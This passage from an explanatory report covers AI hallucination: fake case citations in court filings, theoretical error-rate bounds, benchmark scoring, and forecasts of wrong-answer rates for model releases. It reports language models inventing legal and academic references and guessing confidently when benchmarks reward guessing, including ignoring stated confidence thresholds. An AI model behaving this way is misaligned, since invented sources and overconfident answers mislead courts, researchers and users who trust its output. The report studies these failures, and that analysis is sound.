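At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465, a little more than twice the number for 2025. That would follow a fifteenfold rise in 2025. People without a lawyer account for even more of the US entries, 885 out of 1,492.

Some of the growth must come from better detection and reporting. Judges and opposing lawyers know what to look for, outside contributors supply cases, and Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker. Suppose 5,000 filings a year contain an invented case. If courts mention 2% of them in rulings one year and 6% the next, the database gains 100 entries and then 300, even though the number of such filings hasn't changed. The dates also lag behind the errors, because a court may rule months after a lawyer used the model.

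Some fake citations have affected the outcome of a case. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. The following month the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order. Charlotin lists that case under both the prosecutor and the judge.

Specialist legal research tools retrieve real cases before they write an answer, but a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found that they still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time (cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). The article counted wrong answers and real sources that don't support the claim as hallucinations, so the rate of invented cases was lower. Such tools have since appeared in Charlotin's database. One entry, which names a Lexis product, describes a California court fining a lawyer in April 2026 over three fabricated cases. Vaquill found roughly 30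 to 40 US lawyer entries naming software sold to lawyers and about 57 naming ChatGPT or a GPT model. These counts don't show which is safer, because they don't account for how often lawyers use each one.

### How a lower rate can put more fakes into circulation

The tests measure one of four quantities that determine how many invented citations reach readers:

invented citations in circulation = outputs × citations per output × fabrication rate × share that escapes checking

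Suppose a profession switches to a new model that fabricates half as often. The model is also more popular and cites more sources:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents written with AI each year | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Citations per document | 10 | 20 |
| Fabrication rate | 10% | 5% |
| Share that escapes checking | 20% | 20% |
| Invented citations in circulation | 20,000 | 30,000 |

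The total number of fake citations rises by half, from 20,000 to 30,000. The average document still contains 0.2 fake citations, but the chance that any one of the remaining citations is fake falls from about 2% to 1%. A developer could truthfully report a large improvement while a court or journal has more fakes to deal with. To keep the total at 20,000, checkers would have to let through only 13% of the fakes instead of 20%.

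Son, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, found increases in citation of this kind, and much larger ones, when they gave 90 research-level mathematics problems to eight models without web access. Another AI system then searched for every source the models mentioned.

| Change of model | Mentions of sources per response | Share invented | Invented per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 to V4-Pro | 4.9 to 57.8 | 10.2% to 20.1% | 0.5 to 11.6 |
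| Kimi K2 to K2.6 | 1.9 to 60.0 | 5.3% to 13.8% | 0.1 to 8.3 |
| Qwen3 30B to Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 to 36.7 | 21.5% to 21.0% | 1.4 to 7.7 |
| Qwen3 235B to Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 to 32.7 | 22.2% to 14.7% | 4.5 to 4.8 |

For the larger Qwen model, the rate of fake sources fell while their number rose. Across all four pairs, the newer models mentioned 5.6 times as many sources as the older ones and invented 5.0 times as many, so the overall share that was fake fell slightly, from 19% to 17%. The counts include sources mentioned in the models' reasoning, which users may not see in full. The models cited much less on easier problems.

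Son and colleagues suggest that developers now train models to search and cite, and that the models keep citing when the search tool is missing. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, turning search off in a newer model could be riskier than one would expect from the fabrication rate alone. However, newer models don't always cite more, as GPT-5 mini gave fewer references than its predecessor.

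### Limits on linking fakes to a model generation

Published papers show only the combined effect of how much authors use models, how often the models invent references, and how well authors check them. Invented references made up 0.27% of the total in PubMed Central. Without any checking, that share could result from authors taking 2.7% of their references from a model that invented one in ten, or 27% from a model that invented one in a hundred. Other combinations are possible if authors checked some references. The share of fakes could therefore rise whether models are getting better, getting worse or staying the same.

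Publication dates don't show which models authors used either, because papers take months to reach a journal and authors use old and new models side by side, with and without search. Zhao and colleagues' data on published papers run only to August 2025, so they contain almost nothing from GPT-5, which came out that month, and nothing from the models of 2026. Topaz and colleagues don't attribute every fabricated reference to a language model. They also mention deliberate manipulation and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent research papers.

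Authors can also add to the count of fake references without using a model, by copying one from someone else. Xu and colleagues found the same incorrect reference in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations of it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that seem to exist only because other papers cite them.

Court records rarely identify the AI tool used. Of the 587 US lawyer entries that Vaquill counted, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Even an entry that names ChatGPT may not identify the model, because OpenAI has changed the model behind that name many times. To compare model generations, a court or journal would have to record the model version and whether search was on, both for documents with fake citations and for a sample without them.

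## What theory says about the lowest reachable error rate

Several research groups have proved that language models must sometimes state falsehoods if they have to answer every question or if they closely imitate their training text. Most of these proofs give no error rate, and none sets a minimum above zero for a model that may decline to answer. They can, however, limit how many questions a model answers at a given error rate.

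### Facts that appear once in the training text

A model that never saw a person's birthday in training can only guess it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate from this using Good-Turing estimation, a way to estimate how much a sample has missed.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Take out one mention at random. The chance that the other 999 don't include the same birthday is 200 in 1,000. The next mention in new text is therefore about 20% likely to be of a birthday the model never saw:

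missing share ≈ facts that appear exactly once ÷ all mentions = 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%

The next step depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A text generator is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in real text. About 20% of the birthday statements in real text concern birthdays the model hasn't seen, so a calibrated model makes such statements about as often. It can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so about a fifth of its birthday statements are false, even if the training text had no errors.

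The exact bound subtracts several terms from that fifth. With 99% probability, for *n* training documents,

error rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

The third term is tiny for something like a citation, which has vastly more plausible false versions than true ones. For birthdays it is 300 ÷ 364, or 82 percentage points, which wipes out the 20%. Kalai and Vempala fixed this with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang in the 2025 research paper behind OpenAI's article on hallucination. The new version also allows for prompts and abstentions. For birthdays and *N* training examples, it is

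error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 ÷ 364 − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration

With 20% seen once and no miscalibration, the guaranteed minimum depends heavily on the number of examples:

| Training examples | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

The 1,000 birthdays above illustrate the idea but are too few for the theorem to guarantee anything. At 100 million examples, the lower bound could not be much higher, because the same theorem shows that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1%.

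The minimum also depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine posts about who ate what for lunch, and where. If half of these facts appeared only once in the training data, about half of a calibrated model's statements of this kind would be false. Articles and books usually appear many times, on web pages and CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so the theorem does not require models to invent references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause instead. They make an exception for very recent publications, which fits GhostCite's finding that models invented nearly all the references they dated 2025. The theorem also does not require errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

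Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Training after pretraining can make a model less calibrated and more accurate. In the birthday example, a model that declined whenever the date wasn't in its training data would make no errors. Its miscalibration would be about 20 points, which brings the bound down to zero. OpenAI's researchers describe a simpler system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of fixed questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Abstaining doesn't require a large model either. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence.

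Giving up calibration doesn't help a model that goes on making things up. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration with the innovation rate, the probability that a model produces a statement that isn't in its training text. They assume that at most *K* statements are true and that each of the *U* unseen statements is equally likely to be one of them. Then, with probability at least 1 − *d*,

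error rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K ÷ (d × U))

Suppose *K* is a thousandth of *U* and 5% of the model's output is new. Then, with 95% probability, at least 4.9% of its output is false. More training data doesn't change this unless it lowers the innovation rate. A model that only repeats its training data has an innovation rate of zero and makes no errors of this kind.

The assumption suits birthdays but not reasoning, because a lawyer or a model can combine two statutes and reach a correct conclusion that neither contains. Das and Srivastava tested their result on very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The error rate closely followed the innovation rate, but an "error" was a sentence that couldn't be a review, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for modern language models. They also derive a minimum error rate from the missing share, but this requires dividing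 the share by the number of facts plus one. With a million facts and a missing share of 20%, the guaranteed minimum is at most 0.00002%.

### Why generating is harder than judging

Not all errors concern isolated facts. To cover the rest, OpenAI's researchers compare writing a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Their judging test mixes valid answers from the training distribution with an equal number of random errors. They use the language model itself as the judge and count an answer as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). They then prove that

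error rate ≥ 2 × share misjudged − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can fail. If it accepts a false answer, the model generates that answer at least twice as often as it appears in the test, because all the false answers together make up only half of the test. If it rejects true answers, a calibrated model still produces low-probability answers about as often as real text does, and most of those available are false. For a birthday question, 364 dates are wrong and two replies are valid, the right date and "I don't know". A calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test therefore gets at least 20% − 0.5% = 19.5% of its answers wrong.

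This version can also show when a model's design is at fault. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence with "He", such a model uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. The correct continuations are "her mind" and "his mind", so the model is wrong at least half the time across the two sentences. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this limit.

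Something similar happened when two DeepSeek models were asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A minimum error rate that comes from a model's design can disappear with the next release, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as permanent.

### The incentive to guess

Developers could train models to abstain when unsure, but most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI's researchers found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

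They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and taking off *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention zero. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A 50% threshold has a penalty of 1, a 75% threshold a penalty of 3 and a 90% threshold a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) AA-Omniscience's net score has a penalty of 1, so it rewards any guess that is more likely right than wrong.

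In 2026 *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an experiment on SimpleQA. Four models answered each question twice. The same model then compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The paper reports accuracy and net score, and the difference between them gives the share of wrong answers:

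| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude. All four also lost accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave the check out. With a penalty of 1, all four scored better with the check.

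The researchers also repeated the test with the scoring rule stated in each question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the consistency check, all four still had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the attempted answers were wrong, although the instructions were to answer only if more than 75% sure.

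GPT-5 mini's error rate depended heavily on its instructions. With no scoring rule in the prompt, it got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. When the researchers told it always to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about 9% of the extra attempts were correct. The model had the same facts stored in both runs, so a minimum error rate based on those facts can't explain the difference.

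### Questions that defeat every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give a different kind of proof, based on computability theory. They imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. They define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model in the table then gets at least one question wrong, whatever its architecture or training. In a second version, the right answer to question n differs from the answers of models 1 through n, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

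Mathematicians call this diagonalization because the chosen answers lie along the diagonal of the table. The "truth" in the proof is whatever contradicts the models, so the proof doesn't show that a model must be wrong about case law or drug doses. Under the proof's definition, a model also hallucinates if it gets even one question wrong. Xu and colleagues name some real tasks beyond current models, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. The list doubles in length with each added letter and has more than a million entries at 20 letters.

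Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but dispute its practical importance. A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still make few errors if users rarely ask those questions. Suppose it fails on every question longer than a million characters. If users ask one such question for every billion shorter ones, these failures add at most one error per billion questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, developers can make the probability of an error as small as they like. They argue that when a real model makes errors often, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

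Their theorem shows that the diagonal argument gives a forecaster no minimum error rate, because the argument holds at any rate above zero. This doesn't mean that errors will become rare soon. The theorem assumes nothing about patterns in language, so it could require far more data than exists. It also doesn't cover cases where the training data differs from the questions people ask.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem for all computable models does not apply when a model gets information from outside, such as from a database. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) considers models that may abstain. A model that abstains on every question is useless, so the difficulty is to avoid errors while guaranteeing answers to a large set of questions. The note uses established results to present this as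 a trade-off and claims no new theorem.

### Confidence that the parts of a model do not support

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats the components of a network producing an answer as bidders in an auction, each with some of the relevant knowledge. An ideal answer would report that knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the components supplied, keep every relevant component involved and be the best answer the knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that when components compete over a fact they share, no way of combining them can meet all four conditions.

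For instance, a model may have learned that two countries held trade talks but not how the talks ended. It could invent an agreement, which would sound complete but be false. It could report only that the talks took place, which would be true but less satisfying. Or it could decline to answer, which would leave out even the fact that the talks took place.

Karpowicz also proves versions for components that report probabilities and for the transformer, the usual architecture of language models. The following illustration shows the kind of excess confidence involved. Suppose two components each give one of two possible answers a probability of 80%, and the network adds their scores on a logarithmic scale. The combined probability is

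0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%

That is reasonable if the components have independent evidence. If they rely on the same evidence, the right confidence would be 80%, and the network is overconfident.

An overconfident answer can still be correct, and Karpowicz says the theorem does not prove the output false. The amount of excess confidence also depends on how the analyst divides the network into components. The result therefore can't be converted into an error rate. It applies only under its stated conditions, so the paper's title is broader than the theorem.

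### Validity and breadth

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a simpler problem, language generation in the limit. A program receives an endless stream of valid sentences from an unknown language on a known list of candidates. It has to produce new valid sentences without ever getting a signal that a sentence is wrong. They proved that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors, even when it can never identify the language. However, their algorithm does this by narrowing the range of sentences it produces.

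A simple example shows the trade-off between avoiding errors and covering all valid output. Suppose a "language" consists of all multiples of 2, or of 4, or of 8, and so on, and the program must work out which from the examples 8, 24 and 40. If it writes only multiples of 8, it can't be wrong, but it may leave out valid numbers such as 10. If it writes any even number, it covers everything, but three quarters of its output is wrong if the language is the multiples of 8. Here a number such as 10 would eventually appear among the examples if the language allowed it. In richer collections of languages, more examples may never show which language is the right one.

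Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), made this trade-off precise. For broad classes of languages, a program that goes beyond its examples either produces some invalid sentences or fails to cover all the valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) adds that the limit depends on the collection of languages. For every combination of error rate and breadth, some collection allows that combination but no better one. At the same breadth, the lowest possible error rate could be 1% for one collection and 10% for another.

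A forecaster would have to know which collection resembles English text about medicine or law, and nobody does. Breadth also differs from the share of questions answered, since a model that gives every patient the same correct advice has little breadth but answers every question. The theory explains why removing errors can make output more repetitive, but it doesn't give an error rate for a question-and-answer test.

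### How many facts a model can store

A model may lack even a fact that appears often in its training text if it has no room to store it. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), measured storage in bits, where one bit records a yes-or-no choice and a birthday takes about 8.5. Their models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

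Rare facts take up more of the network. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that models reach 2 bits per parameter when they see each fact 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when they see it 100 times. For a given set of facts, storage sets a maximum on accuracy, apart from lucky guesses:

share known ≤ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits needed for all the facts

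Suppose storing a set of facts takes 200 billion bits. A model with 100 billion parameters that stores 1 bit per parameter can store at most half of the facts. Its wrong-answer rate could be anywhere from zero to about 50%, depending on how often it guesses the rest.

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model can memorise rises in proportion to its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites that paper's estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The estimate is a long extrapolation, to about 2,000 times the size of the 0.5-billion-parameter model used to check the trend. The researchers recommend giving models external sources instead.

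Storage limits are also hard to apply to the leading closed models, because developers rarely publish the models' sizes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates a model's size from how many facts it can recall. Using that estimate to predict how many facts the model can recall would be circular.

### Comparing the bounds with the record

Gemini 4 Argon's wrong-answer rate of about 2% on AA-Omniscience is consistent with the theorems, because the model left about half of the questions without a full answer. The statistical bounds apply to calibrated models or to models that produce new statements they can't verify. A model can avoid both conditions by declining to answer, but this lowers its coverage, the share of questions it answers.

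If a model answers everything it knows and its guesses on the rest are almost always wrong, then

coverage ≤ share known ÷ (1 − error rate among attempts)

A model that can answer half of the questions correctly can attempt at most 53% of them if no more than 5% of its attempts may be wrong. Allowing 20% of attempts to be wrong raises that limit only to 63%. An office that wants answers to 80% of its questions, with at most 5% of those answers wrong, needs a model that can answer at least 76% of the questions correctly. In practice, the model must be able to answer somewhat more, because models don't always distinguish the questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.

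Search raises the share of questions that a model can answer. Errors in reporting a supplied document are also avoidable in principle. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for them, since a system that can check its answer against the source can filter out the mistakes. So the unsupported claims that Fan and colleagues found in answers with search aren't evidence of a permanent minimum error rate. But OpenAI's researchers point out that some causes of error remain, since common scoring rules still reward a guess when the search finds nothing, and search may not help a model count letters.

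Of these results, only the share of facts seen once lets someone calculate an error rate in advance. A developer could count how often each fact of a given kind appears in the training text and predict a pretrained model's error rate on such facts. But outsiders usually can't see that text, and the models people use have had further training that changes how often they abstain. The share seen once is still a useful guide to where a model will have to abstain or search, such as on questions about local meetings or people known only from an obituary.

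For open-weight models with published sizes, storage limits can give a rough maximum for accuracy. OpenAI expects accuracy to stay below 100% on hard tests and in real use, because models cannot determine the answers to some questions. Neither limit prevents the wrong-answer rate from falling to zero. A forecast of that rate for a released model should use zero as the theoretical minimum and allow separately for faulty answer keys.

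## Fitting a trend and forecasting the next release

A straight line through OpenAI's earlier scores would have predicted GPT-6 Astra's accuracy to within 2 points, but it would have predicted nearly twice the actual share of wrong answers. Accuracy usually rises from one release to the next, whereas a developer can change how often a model guesses at any time. A forecaster should therefore predict accuracy and the rate of guessing separately, then combine them to estimate the share of wrong answers.

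### A procedure for fitting the line

1. Choose the quantity. Accuracy and the hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, are enough to calculate the wrong-answer rate.
2. Choose the line. An office tied to one supplier needs that developer's releases. An office that can switch needs the best model available at each date.
3. Transform the scores, using log-odds for accuracy and the logarithm for an error rate.
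4. Fit a straight line against release dates. Release numbers are a poor substitute, because the gap between releases varies from one month to several.
5. Set the floor at zero, as theory allows, and add a point or two for faulty answer keys.
6. Calculate an interval as well as a central forecast.
7. Hold back the latest release, forecast it from the earlier ones, and check whether the line did better than assuming no change.

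The transformation keeps the forecast within possible values. In plain percentages, the line through the four OpenAI accuracies below would reach 100% in March 2028 and keep rising. Log-odds avoid this:

log-odds = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

Log-odds are zero at 50% accuracy and grow without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, and each point of accuracy above 50% raises them by more than the last. With the logarithm of the error rate, a fall from 40% to 20% counts the same as one from 4% to 2%.

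### A backtest on OpenAI's models

Suppose a forecaster in August 2026 had the first four rows of this table, which come from AA-Omniscience v1, and wanted to predict the fifth.

| Model and effort setting | Months after August 2025 | Accuracy | Log-odds | Wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 0 | 40.3% | −0.393 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 4 | 44.3% | −0.229 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 8 | 58.0% | 0.323 | 37% |
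| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 11 | 59.4% | 0.381 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max), held back | 13 | 62.6% | 0.515 | 19% |

The least-squares line for accuracy is

log-odds = −0.430 + 0.0783 × months

At 13 months the line gives 0.588, which converts back to 64.3%. Astra scored 62.6%, so the forecast was 1.7 points too high. A forecast of no change from Sol would have missed by 3.2 points.

The interval was much less impressive. The four scores typically lie 0.127 from the line in log-odds, after allowing for the two numbers the fit had to estimate. For a forecast 7.25 months beyond the average date, the standard error is

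0.127 × √(1 + 1/4 + 7.25² ÷ 68.75) = 0.181

where 68.75 is the sum of the squared distances of the four dates from their average. With only four points, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from 45% to 80% accuracy. The forecast landed closer than the data gave anyone a right to expect.

The same method with logarithms predicts a wrong-answer rate of 34%, with a 95% interval from 25% to 46%. The actual rate was 19%. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Astra's improvement mainly to a fall in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51%, and there was no sign of such a large fall in the earlier scores.

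The interval for wrong answers was also too narrow because the series leaves out GPT-5.1, which came out a month before GPT-5.2 and was wrong on only 32% of the questions. Including it barely changes the central forecast but widens the interval to between 16% and 75%. That interval contains the actual result but is too wide to be useful for planning. Leaving out a release that doesn't fit the trend can make abstention look far more predictable than it is.

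Some figures in the table differ by a point or two from the record above, which relied on estimates for Sol and Astra. Artificial Analysis also put Astra's gain in accuracy at 4 points, not the 3.2 used here. With the earlier accuracies, the line predicts 62.5%, compared with about 62% for Astra, so the result doesn't depend on which set is right. The change of grader in August may also have affected the comparison, but it moved Claude Opus 5's wrong-answer rate by only two or three points, far less than the drop from Sol to Astra.

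The effort setting is a more serious problem because it rises from high to max over the series. GPT-5.2 gained 6 points of accuracy between medium and xhigh, so some of the apparent growth in knowledge may come from longer reasoning. A developer can't add higher settings indefinitely, and an office that uses the default setting may see slower progress than the trend line shows.

### Why a short series can't reveal a floor

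If errors are approaching a minimum above zero, the curve should flatten:

wrong-answer rate = floor + A × e^(−k × months)

This formula has three unknowns, so fitting it to four scores leaves almost no data to test it. The next table shows fits to the first four OpenAI scores, using three assumed floors.

| Assumed floor | Typical miss on the four scores | Forecast for September 2026 | Forecast for September 2028 |
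|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 points | 34% | 17% |
| 20% | 1.3 points | 34% | 24% |
| 30% | 1.4 points | 35% | 30% |

All three curves fit the past about equally well and make nearly the same forecast for the next release, but their forecasts for two years later differ by 13 points. Astra's 19% error rate in September would have disproved a floor of 20% or 30% announced in August.

Adding Astra as a fifth point doesn't fix the method. Wrong answers then fall faster at the end of the series than at the beginning, so the best-fitting floor is below zero, which is impossible.

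Suppose the error rate starts at 20% and falls smoothly. If it halves every year, it will be 10% after one year. If there is a floor of 2% and only the part above it halves, the rate will be 11%. A change of grader can easily produce a one-point difference. After two years the rates are 5% and 6.5%, still only 1.5 points apart, so a forecaster would need many releases, measured in the same way and with error rates already close to the floor, to tell whether there is a floor.

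### Other developers' lines

OpenAI's accuracy is a favourable case for this kind of forecast. Jackson and colleagues recorded accuracies of 39%, 56% and 55% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. A log-odds line through those scores predicts 72% for the end of September 2026, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 48%. Argon's score is from v1.1, but the new questions probably explain little of the forecast error, since Claude Fable 5.1 had almost the same accuracy on both versions. Argon left about half of the questions without a full answer, and its accuracy would probably have been at least somewhat higher if it had answered more of them fully.

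With three points, the 95% interval for Argon runs from below 1% to above 99%. This width is reasonable because three releases provide very little evidence for a forecast.

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both had 46% accuracy, and Opus 4.8 had about 50%. The trend line predicts 50% for Opus 5 in July, but the model scored about 57%.

The best accuracy at each date makes a smoother series, because a record can't fall while the test stays the same. Gemini 3 Pro led with 56% in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 led with 58% in April. By August the leader was Fable 5, released in June, with an accuracy of 65% according to Artificial Analysis. A trend fitted to those three points predicts 66% for September, when Fable 5.1 reached 67%.

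| Release held back | Trend forecast of accuracy | No-change forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 59% | 63% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 72% | 55% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Best model, September 2026 | 66% | 65% | 67% |

On average, the trend missed by about 8 points and the assumption of no change by about 5. The Google case accounts for the whole difference, and without it the trend was slightly better, missing by 3 points against 4. Four cases, one of which shares data with the others, can't establish which method is better. But they are a reason to move a trend forecast somewhat towards no change, especially when it extends more than a few months ahead.

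### Knowledge by trend, abstention by scenario

In a single release, developers can change how readily a model guesses, so it makes sense to forecast accuracy by extending its trend but to work through several possible values for the hallucination rate.

Using the predicted accuracy of 64% for Astra, the scenarios would have been:

if Astra guessed as often as Sol: 36% × 92% = 33% wrong

if Astra guessed as often as GPT-5.1: 36% × 51% = 18% wrong

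Nobody outside OpenAI could have known in August which scenario to expect, but the second was a real possibility because the company had already released a model with that rate. An office could have planned for both scenarios and tested Astra before changing its checks.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of knowledge, as Argon's result shows. Anyone who can run the test should also run it with an instruction to answer every question. Accuracy will then include more lucky guesses, but it won't fall when a developer makes a model more cautious. The resulting scores are better for fitting a trend, though published leaderboards don't include them.

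For the wrong-answer rate itself, past changes give a simple range without any curve. The record above includes nine changes of model, and Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon makes ten. Dividing each new wrong-answer rate by the old one gives ratios from 0.50 for Astra to about 2.1 for Carbon. Five of the ten releases had a higher rate than the model they replaced. If the next change is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of these changes, the chance that it lies between the lowest and highest is

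(10 − 1) ÷ (10 + 1) = 82%

If a model is wrong on 20% of questions, its successor would therefore be wrong on 10% to 42%. The 82% is approximate because the ten changes aren't a random sample and some of them involve the same model. Before September the lowest ratio was 0.55, and Astra's ratio fell just below it.

### Earlier predictions that hallucination would be solved

People have been forecasting the end of hallucination since at least 2023, usually without naming a test. Crovitz reports in *AI gets accurate* that Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against this prediction. Marcus then reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still made errors 20% of the time.

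By the end of 2025, whether models met that 20% threshold depended on the test, and Suleyman doesn't seem to have chosen one. Only 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses to ChatGPT-like prompts had a major error, which would count as a success. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were each wrong on 32% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, and Opus 4.5 failed on 30% of HalluHard's items even with web search. In the ordinary sense of the words, the prediction was wrong, since courts and journals were finding more invented citations than ever.

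Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more cautious during a visit to India the same month. He expected the problem to be in a "much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", or between December 2024 and June 2025, and said people would no longer be talking about it by then (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will*).

The last part was clearly wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI itself reported that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1 on PersonQA, and that September it published a paper on the causes of hallucination. The main claim, "much better", is harder to score because it fits only some of the evidence. By 2025, models with search were far better at short factual questions, and GPT-4 had already invented many fewer references than GPT-3.5. But o3 was still wrong on 54% of AA-Omniscience's questions.

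O'Brien also quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who said "This isn't fixable". Three years later, models still make factual errors, though an open-ended prediction can never be confirmed. Bender also predicted, more specifically, that models might be right more often but that the remaining failures would probably be obscure and harder for readers to notice. That has held up well. Models do worst on little-known facts, and search removes invented sources more effectively than it removes real sources that don't support the claim. Bender's argument that correct answers are correct only by chance fits the record less well, since Argon was right on about 96% of its attempts.

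Two later optimistic forecasts had similar problems. Crovitz predicted that models would "begin to stop" making things up in 2024, which almost any improvement would satisfy. Crovitz was also co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which stood to gain from the solution the article recommended because it licensed its ratings of news sources to Microsoft for its AI products. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024) appeared in April, a year before OpenAI reported the high rates for o3, but "solvable" might mean only that a solution was known.

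Current betting questions still leave their wording open to interpretation. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* stood at 8% in November 2025. Its successor, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, stood at 40% in February 2026. The person who created each question decides its outcome, so the 40% combines a forecast about models with a forecast about what that person will accept as "fixed".

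A forecasting question needs a stated test version, grader, setting, threshold and date so that anyone can score it. An example is "Will the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience v1.1 in December 2027 have at least 80% accuracy and a wrong-answer rate of 5% or less, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader?"

### Whether reliability improves as fast as capability

An average error rate doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistakes every time, or whether its confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and others at Princeton University, 2026) measures both for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months. They ran each task five times, using 165 general research tasks from the GAIA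 benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

Their reliability score averages three things: consistency between runs, the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, and robustness to rephrased instructions and technical faults. It rose only a little over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In an update, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

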